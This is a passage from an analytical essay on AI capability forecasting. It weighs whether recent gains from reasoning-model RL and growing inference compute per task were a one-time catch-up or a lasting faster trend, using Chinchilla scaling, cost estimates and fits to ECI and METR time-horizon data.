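Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given *training* budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. But a company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every token the model generates, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. It may therefore prefer a smaller model trained on more tokens than the ratio recommends.

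The corrected formula gives the price of doing this. Each model in the table reaches Chinchilla's loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 100 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 | 0.25 |

The first halving of model size adds 30% to training compute, or about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and saves $7 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP on every token, so it reduces total compute once the model has processed more than about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. The second halving quadruples training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data is enough to reach the target loss, because the loss from limited size alone exceeds it. The exact numbers in the last row are doubtful, since the original experiments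 used no more than about 500 billion tokens, but the overall pattern explains why developers can't keep shrinking models.

By late 2024, developers had moved a long way in this direction. DeepSeek-V3's training compute works out at roughly 14 trillion tokens, or about 370 for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses per token. (It is a mixture-of-experts model, so the comparison with Chinchilla's 20 is loose.)

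This shift has no clear end date, and its effect on the pace of progress is hard to isolate. It should have made pretraining look slightly less productive, because companies gave up some training efficiency for cheaper answers. The benefit may have come later, with reasoning models, whose long answers are easier to afford if each token costs a half or a quarter as much.

### How well the comparison with reasoning RL holds

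RL resembles the Chinchilla correction in that developers had been using far too little of something useful, first tokens and then RL. In both cases, the first gains from fixing this were larger than the later gains from scaling everything up at the best ratio. This similarity supports the catch-up reading, and nothing in the history suggests that a reallocation can keep producing gains at its initial rate.

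Chinchilla had the same training objective as Gopher, almost the same network design and much the same data source, but a better ratio of model size to training data. RL, by contrast, added a new training signal and made long answers worth the extra compute, which gave companies another way to turn compute into better results. A new kind of training leaves developers more to discover than a corrected ratio does.

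The gain from reasoning models was also larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made inference much more expensive. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, that is about 20 months of progress, compared with 8 to 14 months for Chinchilla. The two gains are still roughly similar in size, and a one-time change could easily produce the larger one, since the move to transformers was worth far more than either.

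A one-time gain from RL is much easier to mistake for a steeper trend than the gain from the Chinchilla rule was, because companies raised RL compute over several generations of models. A developer could adopt that rule in full with its next model, so the gain arrived as a single jump.

RL's value may also grow with scale, as the transformer's did. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers this likely but the evidence inconclusive, and the experiments in which larger models gained more from RL also suggest it. If so, the gap between a reasoning model and a conventional one of the same size will keep widening after parity as long as pretraining grows. That would make the return on total compute permanently higher than it was before 2024, as happened on a smaller scale with Chinchilla, but this alone would not keep progress as fast as it was in the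 catch-up years.

### A trend made of one-time gains

Those who see a lasting faster trend can accept everything above and still argue that a series of one-time gains can add up to a trend. The switch to transformers, the Chinchilla correction and the move to reasoning models each happened once. Yet Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. If a new gain tends to arrive when an old one runs out, the end of the RL catch-up is no reason to expect a slowdown.

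The history gives this reply some support. An observer in 2018 could have shown that compute for the largest training runs was about to stall, but probably would not have guessed that language models would take over. Forecasters who count only sources of progress that are already visible will tend to be too pessimistic.

But the history contains fewer gains than the smooth trend suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one change in network design produced 72% of the improvement over eleven years. The improvement looked gradual because the new design became more valuable as compute grew. Two large gains in eleven years are too few to establish how often such gains arrive, and anyone looking back from a period of fast progress will find gains that arrived in time to sustain it.

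The reply also supports a lower rate than its defenders need. Gundlach and colleagues' total amounts to a 2.1-fold improvement a year, including one-time gains. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about three years. If companies got the tenfold gain from reasoning models in 18 months, which is plausible, methods were improving about 4.6-fold a year. Keeping up that pace would require another gain of the same size every 18 months, about twice as often as the long-run average. That could happen, since far more researchers and compute are now devoted to finding improvements than in 2017, but the older record doesn't show large gains arriving that often. The record supports a return to a long-run rate that already includes occasional large discoveries, which is faster than a forecast based on growth in compute alone.

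Much also depends on whether total training compute keeps growing, because the largest past gains needed that growth to reach their full value. Parity alone does not threaten that growth, and even a slowdown in total compute might take a while to show up in the gains from new methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company triples its training compute in a year and finds that its new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones. If it had tested both at the previous year's scale, it would have found them only 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest over one year, but over a decade, as with the LSTM and the transformer, it can account for most of the measured gain.

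## Spending more compute per task after training reaches parity

Parity limits how fast RL compute can grow, but a finished model can still use more compute on each task. A developer can let the model reason for longer, run many attempts at the same problem, or split a large job among several agents. Ord expects most future gains from RL to require more compute per task, with the number of reasoning tokens, and so the cost of deployment, rising by orders of magnitude.

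Longer reasoning and parallel attempts help in different ways. In one long attempt, a model can explore, find its own mistakes and go back. Parallel attempts only give it more chances. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$ is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, but reaching the same chance when $p$ is 0.1% takes about 2,300. Parallel attempts are therefore useful mainly for problems the model already solves sometimes, and only if a test or proof checker can identify a correct one.

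### How much of the first gain needed longer answers

RL improved the first reasoning models' answers at a given length and also made much longer answers worthwhile. Ord tried to separate these two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had trained from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each benchmark, he compared the base model's score, the score on the reasoning model's trend line at the base model's answer length, and the reasoning model's score with full-length answers.

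| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier credited about half of the gain to RL and half to longer answers. However, they measured the effect of RL with the model's reasoning mode switched off, and the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model.

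Ord's percentages depend on the order in which he adds the two changes, RL first and then tokens. If he added the tokens first, the base model would probably gain little from having 30 times as many, because it hadn't learned to use them, and most of the improvement would be attributed to RL. The table is a good guide to how much more compute per task the gains require, but it can't show that RL mattered little. It also covers only one pair of models from one company, and scores near 0% or 100% distort a straight trend line.

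Ord reports two objections to his emphasis on longer answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. If so, progress depends less on compute per task than Ord thinks. Josh You replied that the increase in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from more RL. In that case, extra compute per task can't replace the lost growth in RL compute for long.

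Results from later models give Hendrycks some support. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out hacking tasks and estimates a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, this horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, even though the testers capped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Larger budgets therefore can't explain the whole trend, but newer models could still have gained by using more tokens, since older ones may have stopped well short of the cap.

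*Think Fast*, from June 2026, tests models that aren't allowed to write out any reasoning. Under this restriction, frontier models manage only tasks that take a person roughly three minutes, and that length has doubled about once a year since 2019. Both the task length and its growth rate are far below AISI's figures, although the two use different tasks. Recent progress has clearly depended on written reasoning, but this doesn't settle the dispute between Ord and Hendrycks, because testing models without written reasoning doesn't measure how much better they have become at using a fixed number of tokens.

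### Spending more compute than the model used in training

Early reasoning models benefited from extra tokens only up to a limit. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) links that limit to training. A model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during RL may improve with longer answers up to that length but gain nothing more from using a million. If a million tokens do improve its results, Tillman calls this compute extrapolation.

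Compute extrapolation matters a great deal for the catch-up reading because it lets the useful length of an answer grow faster than RL compute. Without it, a developer who wants a model to use ten times as many tokens per task must also train it on attempts ten times as long, which raises RL compute about tenfold if the number of attempts stays the same. After parity, RL compute can grow only about fourfold a year, so the useful length of an answer would grow no faster than that unless the developer trained on fewer attempts.

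Tillman sets the training limit, $N$, so that tasks using more than $N$ FLOP account for at most 1% of training compute. A few unusually long attempts, from which the model learned little, therefore don't affect the result. He then describes compute extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope, $p$, compares actual performance with the curve $f$ that fits the results below $N$:

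$$\text{performance at } F = f(N) + p\,[\,f(F) - f(N)\,]$$

For example, suppose a model scores 60% at $N$ and the fitted curve predicts 80% at ten times $N$. If the model reaches 70%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that extra compute works as well beyond the training range as within it, and a slope of 0 would mean that extra compute beyond that range doesn't improve the score.

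Spending more compute per task sustains a faster trend only if the ceiling or the slope keeps rising from one generation to the next. If the ceiling stays at 20 times $N$, a developer gains a one-time increase of 1.3 orders of magnitude in useful compute per task. After that, useful compute per task again grows only as fast as $N$. Tillman expects both the ceiling and the slope to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and coordinating many agents, and thinks that in many cases the ceiling may be extremely high or absent.

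He thinks the change happened in roughly the last twelve months, and perhaps only in some fields. He thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were still limited to the lengths they had used in training. Outsiders can't check this directly because companies don't publish how much compute each training task used, but results from large budgets fit his account. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones, and METR (2026) also thinks new models matter most at high spending. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch, a recent model kept making progress with up to a billion tokens.

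Probably few training attempts were that long. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each. At a billion tokens per attempt, it would have taken about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, more than ten times the total for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. This estimate is too high if the model spends most of its tokens rereading its own notes, which takes less compute than writing, and a developer could train on far fewer attempts. Even so, compute extrapolation seems the likelier explanation.

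Older evidence points the other way. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. The two findings can both be true if each generation levels off later than the one before. The point at which performance levels off also depends on the subject. In AISI's tests, every model reached a plateau within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, while scores on one set of software tasks were still rising at ten times the budget normally allowed in public tests. An agent can test its code by running it, but it has no such check on medical advice.

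### From the price of a question to the price of a person

A company will rarely pay an AI more for a task than it would pay a person. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour for each question, the AI's cost per question could rise by about 2.2 orders of magnitude before it reached the specialist's $50.

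*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a person who works twice as long also costs twice as much, so a large AI bill for a large job is no sign of poor returns. Redwood expects an AI's costs to rise at first in proportion to the length of the task. Beyond some length, performance starts to level off and each further improvement takes more and more compute. Better models lower the cost somewhat and extend the range in which costs stay proportional.

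AISI's data show something like the proportional part. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, the researchers found the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded. That number grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so the cheapest successes didn't become more expensive relative to a person as tasks got longer. (AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted power, so they can be only loosely right.)

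For a single generation of models, the returns are worse. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per hacking task lengthened AISI's 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 7 times the length for 20 times the tokens, which corresponds to

$$h \propto T^{0.65}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $T$ the number of tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the horizon by about 4.5.

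The table converts tokens to dollars using the method in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which averages posted prices assuming three input tokens for every output token. Grok 4's launch prices were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which gives an average of $6 per million. The table values human labour at $100 an hour. Its last two rows extrapolate the measured relation by two tenfold steps.

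| Tokens per task | AI cost | 80% horizon | Human cost for a task of that length | AI cost relative to human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $15 | 2 hours | $200 | 8% |
| 50 million | $300 | 14 hours | $1,400 | 21% |
| 500 million | $3,000 | 62 hours | $6,200 | 48% |
| 5 billion | $30,000 | 280 hours | $28,000 | 107% |

On these assumptions, spending per task can rise from 50 million tokens to almost a hundred times that before a person becomes cheaper. Over that range, the horizon grows from about two working days to seven working weeks, a little over four doublings.

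This estimate is rough because the exponent comes from two measurements on one kind of task. The token price matters most. With each tenfold step, AI cost relative to human cost rises only 2.2-fold, so tokens at a tenth of the price would allow nearly three more steps. The price of $6 per million tokens may be too high, because agents mostly reread text, for which companies often charge less. However, failed attempts and checking the work add to the cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on the organisation's own tasks, in which none met its standard for an employee.

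Human pay also doesn't limit spending on work that people can't do at all. A company or government might spend millions of dollars on a single scientific problem if the answer is worth that much. At $6 per million tokens, $1 million buys about 170 billion tokens, over 3,000 times AISI's largest budget in the table.

A model that needed fewer tokens for the same task could also increase its compute per task further before it cost as much as a human. Making models larger may not reduce token use. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested models of different sizes from one family, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The larger models solved longer problems, with diminishing returns to size, but did not consistently use fewer tokens. Better training has reduced token use more. o3 needed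 about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same accuracy, and AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, although they do worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks.

### What falling prices add

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, mainly objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Roodman and Bye reported in September 2026 that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the 30-cent model's GPQA Diamond score just under 18 months later, for $0.0004 a question.

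The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from lost profit rather than cheaper computing. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME.

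Zhu found that prices fell much more slowly across the whole market. For models of equal measured capability, the posted price per token fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and it didn't fall from January to July 2026. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to get a given score, while Zhu follows the average relation between price and capability for all models on sale. Zhu also couldn't establish a decline in the price of a completed task, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

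Zhu also found that the average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly over the period, and this result matters more for progress at the frontier. Buyers got more capability for their money because better models replaced worse ones at similar prices. A developer therefore can't count on next year's newest model costing a thirteenth as much per token as this year's.

For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't add a 13-fold yearly price fall to the gains from better training. Much of the price fall comes from better training, which now lets a small new model match the score of a large old one. Adding the two would count that improvement once as progress in models and again as a bigger budget per task.

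Falling prices shorten the wait between an AI's first success at a task and its ordinary use for that task. The table shows how long an AI would take to match the cost of human labour if it first completed a task at 10 or 100 times that cost and prices then fell at a steady rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Starting at 10 times human cost | Starting at 100 times human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | 6 months | 13 months |
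| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold | 18 months | 36 months |

The first row is too optimistic for anything that takes more than a few quarters, because the fall slows with time.

### Records and wide deployment

Two forecasts of the same milestone can therefore differ by a year or more even if the forecasters agree about the technology. One may be predicting when any model first completes a month-long project at any price, while the other may be predicting when thousands of companies can hand such projects to an AI for less than they pay their staff.

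Benchmark trends are closer to showing the best that models can do than how they perform in ordinary use. Testers often allow budgets that few customers would pay for, and AISI recommends even higher ones because a low cap understates what a model can do. High budgets make sense for judging danger, where a single success may be enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in *The Epoch Brief* in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Nobody would pay that for an ordinary query, but a criminal or an intelligence agency could easily afford it.

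Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy or take over most research usually concern abilities that companies can deploy widely, so the number of copies matters as much as what one copy can do. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the world could soon have up to nearly 2 billion AI agents if they run on cheap models. If each agent needed 100 times as much computing capacity, the same chips would support about 20 million. If record scores depend on heavy compute per task, a forecaster who extrapolates them and then assumes billions of workers at that level is counting the same compute twice.

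### Whether higher spending per task is also a catch-up

Compute per task started low, as RL compute did. Chatbots used to answer in a few hundred tokens, and Ord's comparison shows a thirtyfold increase within one generation of models. The total supply of chips hadn't grown nearly as fast, but companies could afford the increase because short answers had been so cheap and because they could reserve long ones for hard questions.

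In wide deployment, that supply eventually sets the pace. The compute available for each task grows at

$$\text{growth per task} = \frac{\text{growth in inference capacity}}{\text{growth in the number of tasks}}$$

Li measured 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for running AI agents. At that rate, increasing compute thirtyfold for every task would take 2.2 years if the number of tasks stayed the same. If the number of tasks doubled each year, compute per task could grow only 2.3-fold a year, and the same increase would take about four years. Larger models would slow the growth in tokens further, because each token takes more compute.

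If tokens per task grow 4.6 times a year, AISI's exponent of 0.65 implies that the time horizon grows 2.7 times a year, or about 1.4 doublings. If the number of tasks also doubles each year, tokens per task grow only 2.3 times, and the gain falls to about 0.8 doublings a year. At a fixed budget, AISI's time horizon has been doubling about 2.6 times a year. Growth in tokens per task could therefore add noticeably to progress, but it couldn't replace most of the progress that has come from better models.

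MIRI's figures lead to a similar conclusion. Making up for one order of magnitude less training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. To replace a year of fourfold growth in training compute, developers would have to increase inference compute per task about sevenfold. Capacity grew by less than that, so it would fall short even if use stayed flat.

A company can concentrate compute on fewer tasks, and it will do so to set records. If tokens per task started at 50 million and grew 4.6-fold a year, the AI would cost as much as a person after almost three years. If they grew tenfold every four months, this would take about eight months. Higher spending can therefore sustain fast progress in records for a short time or add a smaller amount to progress for several years.

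The rapid part of this growth is a catch-up, and You was right to call it a one-off. But compute per task should still grow faster than it did before 2024, when developers had little reason to use more compute on longer answers. As long as inference capacity grows faster than the number of tasks, each year's models can use more compute per task than the previous year's did.

The main reason to expect more than a one-time gain is that progress has been faster at larger compute budgets. On hacking tasks, AISI's trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. If each new generation keeps getting more out of the same large budget, progress at that budget could stay faster even if the budget doesn't grow. But one year of models is too little to distinguish this from a one-time gain, because developers may only just have learned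 to make budgets of that size useful.

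## What capability trends show before and after reasoning models

Trends in measured capability are a more direct test of the catch-up reading than compute estimates. If the gains are a one-time catch-up, capability should have started rising faster when reasoning models arrived, and its growth should slow again after parity.

### When the speed-up began

In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the record score on the ECI. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Of 5,000 dates tested for the break, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it.

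Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. In 2,000 random resamples of the data, it scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

The 90% interval for the start of the speed-up runs from March 2023 to August 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 2024. Taken literally, the speed-up began before any reasoning model was available, which makes it harder to credit reasoning models for it.

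Epoch AI later fitted separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using scores up to 1 September 2026 and not requiring the lines to meet. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and by 6 points a year across the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

### Why the dates and rates differ

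The early break could easily come from forcing the two lines to meet. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line in the later fit is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A joined pair of lines can represent a jump only as a steeper rise that starts earlier. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other one in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A joined fit could therefore put the break in spring 2024 even if the real change came in September.

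The slower rate depends heavily on where the data start. In the December data, the record score rose 17 points in the 15 months up to GPT-4 in March 2023, though the scores of the earliest models are very uncertain (the interval for Google's GLaM spans 27 points). Progress then stalled, and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.3 points higher in the later data. A fit that starts with GPT-4 includes this stall but not the earlier rise, which helps explain why it gives 6 points a year instead of 8.

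The stall ended before reasoning models arrived. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. If that is the fair comparison, reasoning models improved only about a quarter faster than the models they replaced, and the usual contrast between 14 and 6 points a year overstates the change. However, starting the year at the end of a stall makes the non-reasoning trend look faster. Some of the later non-reasoning models may also have improved partly through RL or training on text that reasoning models wrote, even though they answer without long reasoning themselves.

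### METR's doubling times

METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models on its enlarged task collection, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated doubling time now depends on which tasks and period are used.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
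| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the effect of the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the second row, the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Its 95% interval for the new doubling time, 107 to 161 days, overlaps a good deal with the old interval, 129 to 211 days.

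Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that METR had timed only a few times or not at all. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. An error that varies with task difficulty could change it, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

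While RL compute was growing fastest, AI capabilities improved less than some forecasters had expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

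### How much of the progress RL growth could explain

These fits put a rough limit on the share of recent progress that growth in RL compute could have caused. If everything else kept improving at the earlier rate, growth in RL compute can explain at most the excess over that rate.

| Comparison | Earlier rate per year | Later rate per year | Excess as a share of later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
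| ECI, joined lines with a break in April 2024 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 46% |
| ECI, other models and reasoning models | 6.4 points | 14.2 points | 55% |
| ECI, other models from February 2024 and reasoning models | 11.2 points | 14.2 points | 21% |
| Time horizon, long-run trend and models since 2023 | 1.9 doublings | 2.8 doublings | 33% |

The last figure is probably somewhat low, because the long-run trend includes the recent years. All four could be too high if better data and methods caused part of the excess, or too low if gains from pretraining shrank while companies moved compute to RL. Still, if the share is between a fifth and a little over half, the slowdown after parity would be milder than the strongest versions of the catch-up reading imply.

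### Predicting later results from earlier ones

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested the speed-up in a way closer to forecasting. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, in which $t$ is time and the other letters are constants.

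| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for others | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with an optional break | One or two joined lines | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
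| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises ever faster |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch fitted each curve to the results up to a cutoff date, then used it to predict the later ones. For the ECI, the first cutoff was in June 2024. Epoch then added one result at a time and repeated the test, measuring the errors over several periods, with six months chosen in advance as the main one. This is a harder test than comparing how closely the curves fit past data, because a curve with many parameters can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

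Epoch also varied the data. One version kept only record-setting models, another kept the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used daily values, partly so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. To test the ranking, Epoch removed one result at a time, or a tenth of the days, and noted which curves could then overtake the top-ranked one.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Besides the initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the test doesn't settle how fast progress is or whether it is still speeding up.

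WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single linear trend predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed their RL at this kind of work. If so, the faster trend on other benchmarks partly reflects what companies chose to train models to do. An acceleration on WeirdML could also have gone undetected, because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

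None of the eight curves can speed up and later slow down again, so the test can't detect the pattern expected from a one-time catch-up. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and much more inference compute. The split would predict well whichever of these changes mattered most.

### Progress since RL compute neared parity

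xAI may have reached parity in GPU-hours in July 2025, and OpenAI could have done so by the end of that year. The ECI shows no slowdown at the frontier over this period. In Epoch AI's later data, a line through the six record-setting models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14 points a year, and one through the eight from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 rises by 17.

OpenAI set ten of the 13 records, so its parity date matters most here. Four of its five records since August 2025 came from "Pro" versions, which use more compute per answer. Comparing OpenAI's standard versions removes much of the effect of that extra compute. The table also includes xAI because it came closest to announcing parity.

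| Models | Gain per year up to mid-2025 | Gain per year since |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models from all companies | 14 points | 17 points |
| OpenAI's standard versions (o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.5 points | 12 points |
| xAI (Grok-2, Grok 4, Grok 4.6) | 28 points | 8.5 points |

OpenAI's standard models kept improving at almost exactly the same pace. The record's slightly faster growth may therefore come from Pro versions and from Anthropic, whose models have improved unusually quickly since late 2025.

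xAI's numbers look much more like a catch-up. Grok gained 16 points in the seven months before parity and only 9 in the 13 months after it. Parity is probably not the whole reason, since xAI started well behind its rivals and had also enlarged its pretraining runs enormously, and a company that is catching up with others can copy methods that already work. But it is the only company with a public date for something like parity, and its progress did slow sharply afterwards.

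Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data, 162.5, on 9 June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat it, although the trend line had reached 164.5 by then. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because two earlier gaps between records lasted about 100 days. The data also exclude models released after mid-August, and a slowdown that began in 2026 should be easier to see in their scores.

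### How large a slowdown the data could hide

Parity could take a year or more to show in these scores. Suppose it cuts RL's contribution to a fifth of its previous size and nothing else changes. If progress without RL growth would be 6.4 points a year, total progress falls from 14.2 points a year to about 8. If it would be 11.2, the total falls only to about 11.8. The table gives the predicted record score for 9 June 2026 in each case.

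| Start of the slowdown | Rate falls to 8 points a year | Rate falls to 11.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 156.1 | 159.7 |
| 1 January 2026 | 159.2 | 160.9 |
| 1 April 2026 | 160.8 | 161.5 |
| No slowdown | 162.0 | 162.0 |

Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5's score a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. This is strong evidence against a large slowdown starting in mid-2025, and some evidence against one starting at the beginning of 2026. The score is consistent with everything else in the table. For December 2026, the trend predicts a record score of about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175, so even a new record this month might not settle the question.

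A steady slope therefore rules out only the possibility that growth in RL compute caused most of the progress, slowed in 2025, and was not replaced by anything else. The catch-up reading could still hold if OpenAI reached parity later than outsiders think, or if models trained after parity took months to reach the public. More compute per task or larger gains from pretraining could also have made up for the slowdown for a time. The same scores also fit the new-trend reading, if better methods were the main cause of progress from the beginning.

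### Forecasts of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, predicts a plateau in the near future, not just a slowdown to the old rate. It combines a component for base models with one for reasoning and compares three shapes of growth. The forecast comes from the shape with by far the smallest errors, a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve that levels off.

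METR has not adopted such a curve. On its page of results, METR objects that growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing, and that small changes in early data can then move the predicted plateau enormously. The simplest sigmoid shows why:

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

$K$ is the plateau, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the date at which the horizon $h$ reaches half of $K$. Long before $t_0$, the curve nearly matches the exponential $K e^{r(t-t_0)}$. Doubling $K$ and moving $t_0$ one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged, so early data fit plateaus of 20, 40 and 400 hours about equally well.

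Even at $t_0$, halfway to the plateau, the sigmoid is only one doubling below the exponential. Measurements of recent models are too imprecise to detect a gap that small. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans more than three and a half doublings. The reanalysis also measured its errors on the data used for fitting, and it acknowledges that its comparison with METR's exponential isn't rigorous, because its model has more parameters.

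Results so far in 2026 are evidence against an early plateau. In January, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the record to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. In February, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the same day that it issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours. A plateau at some longer horizon is still possible, but METR's older tasks would be poorly suited to detecting it.

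### METR's November 2026 update

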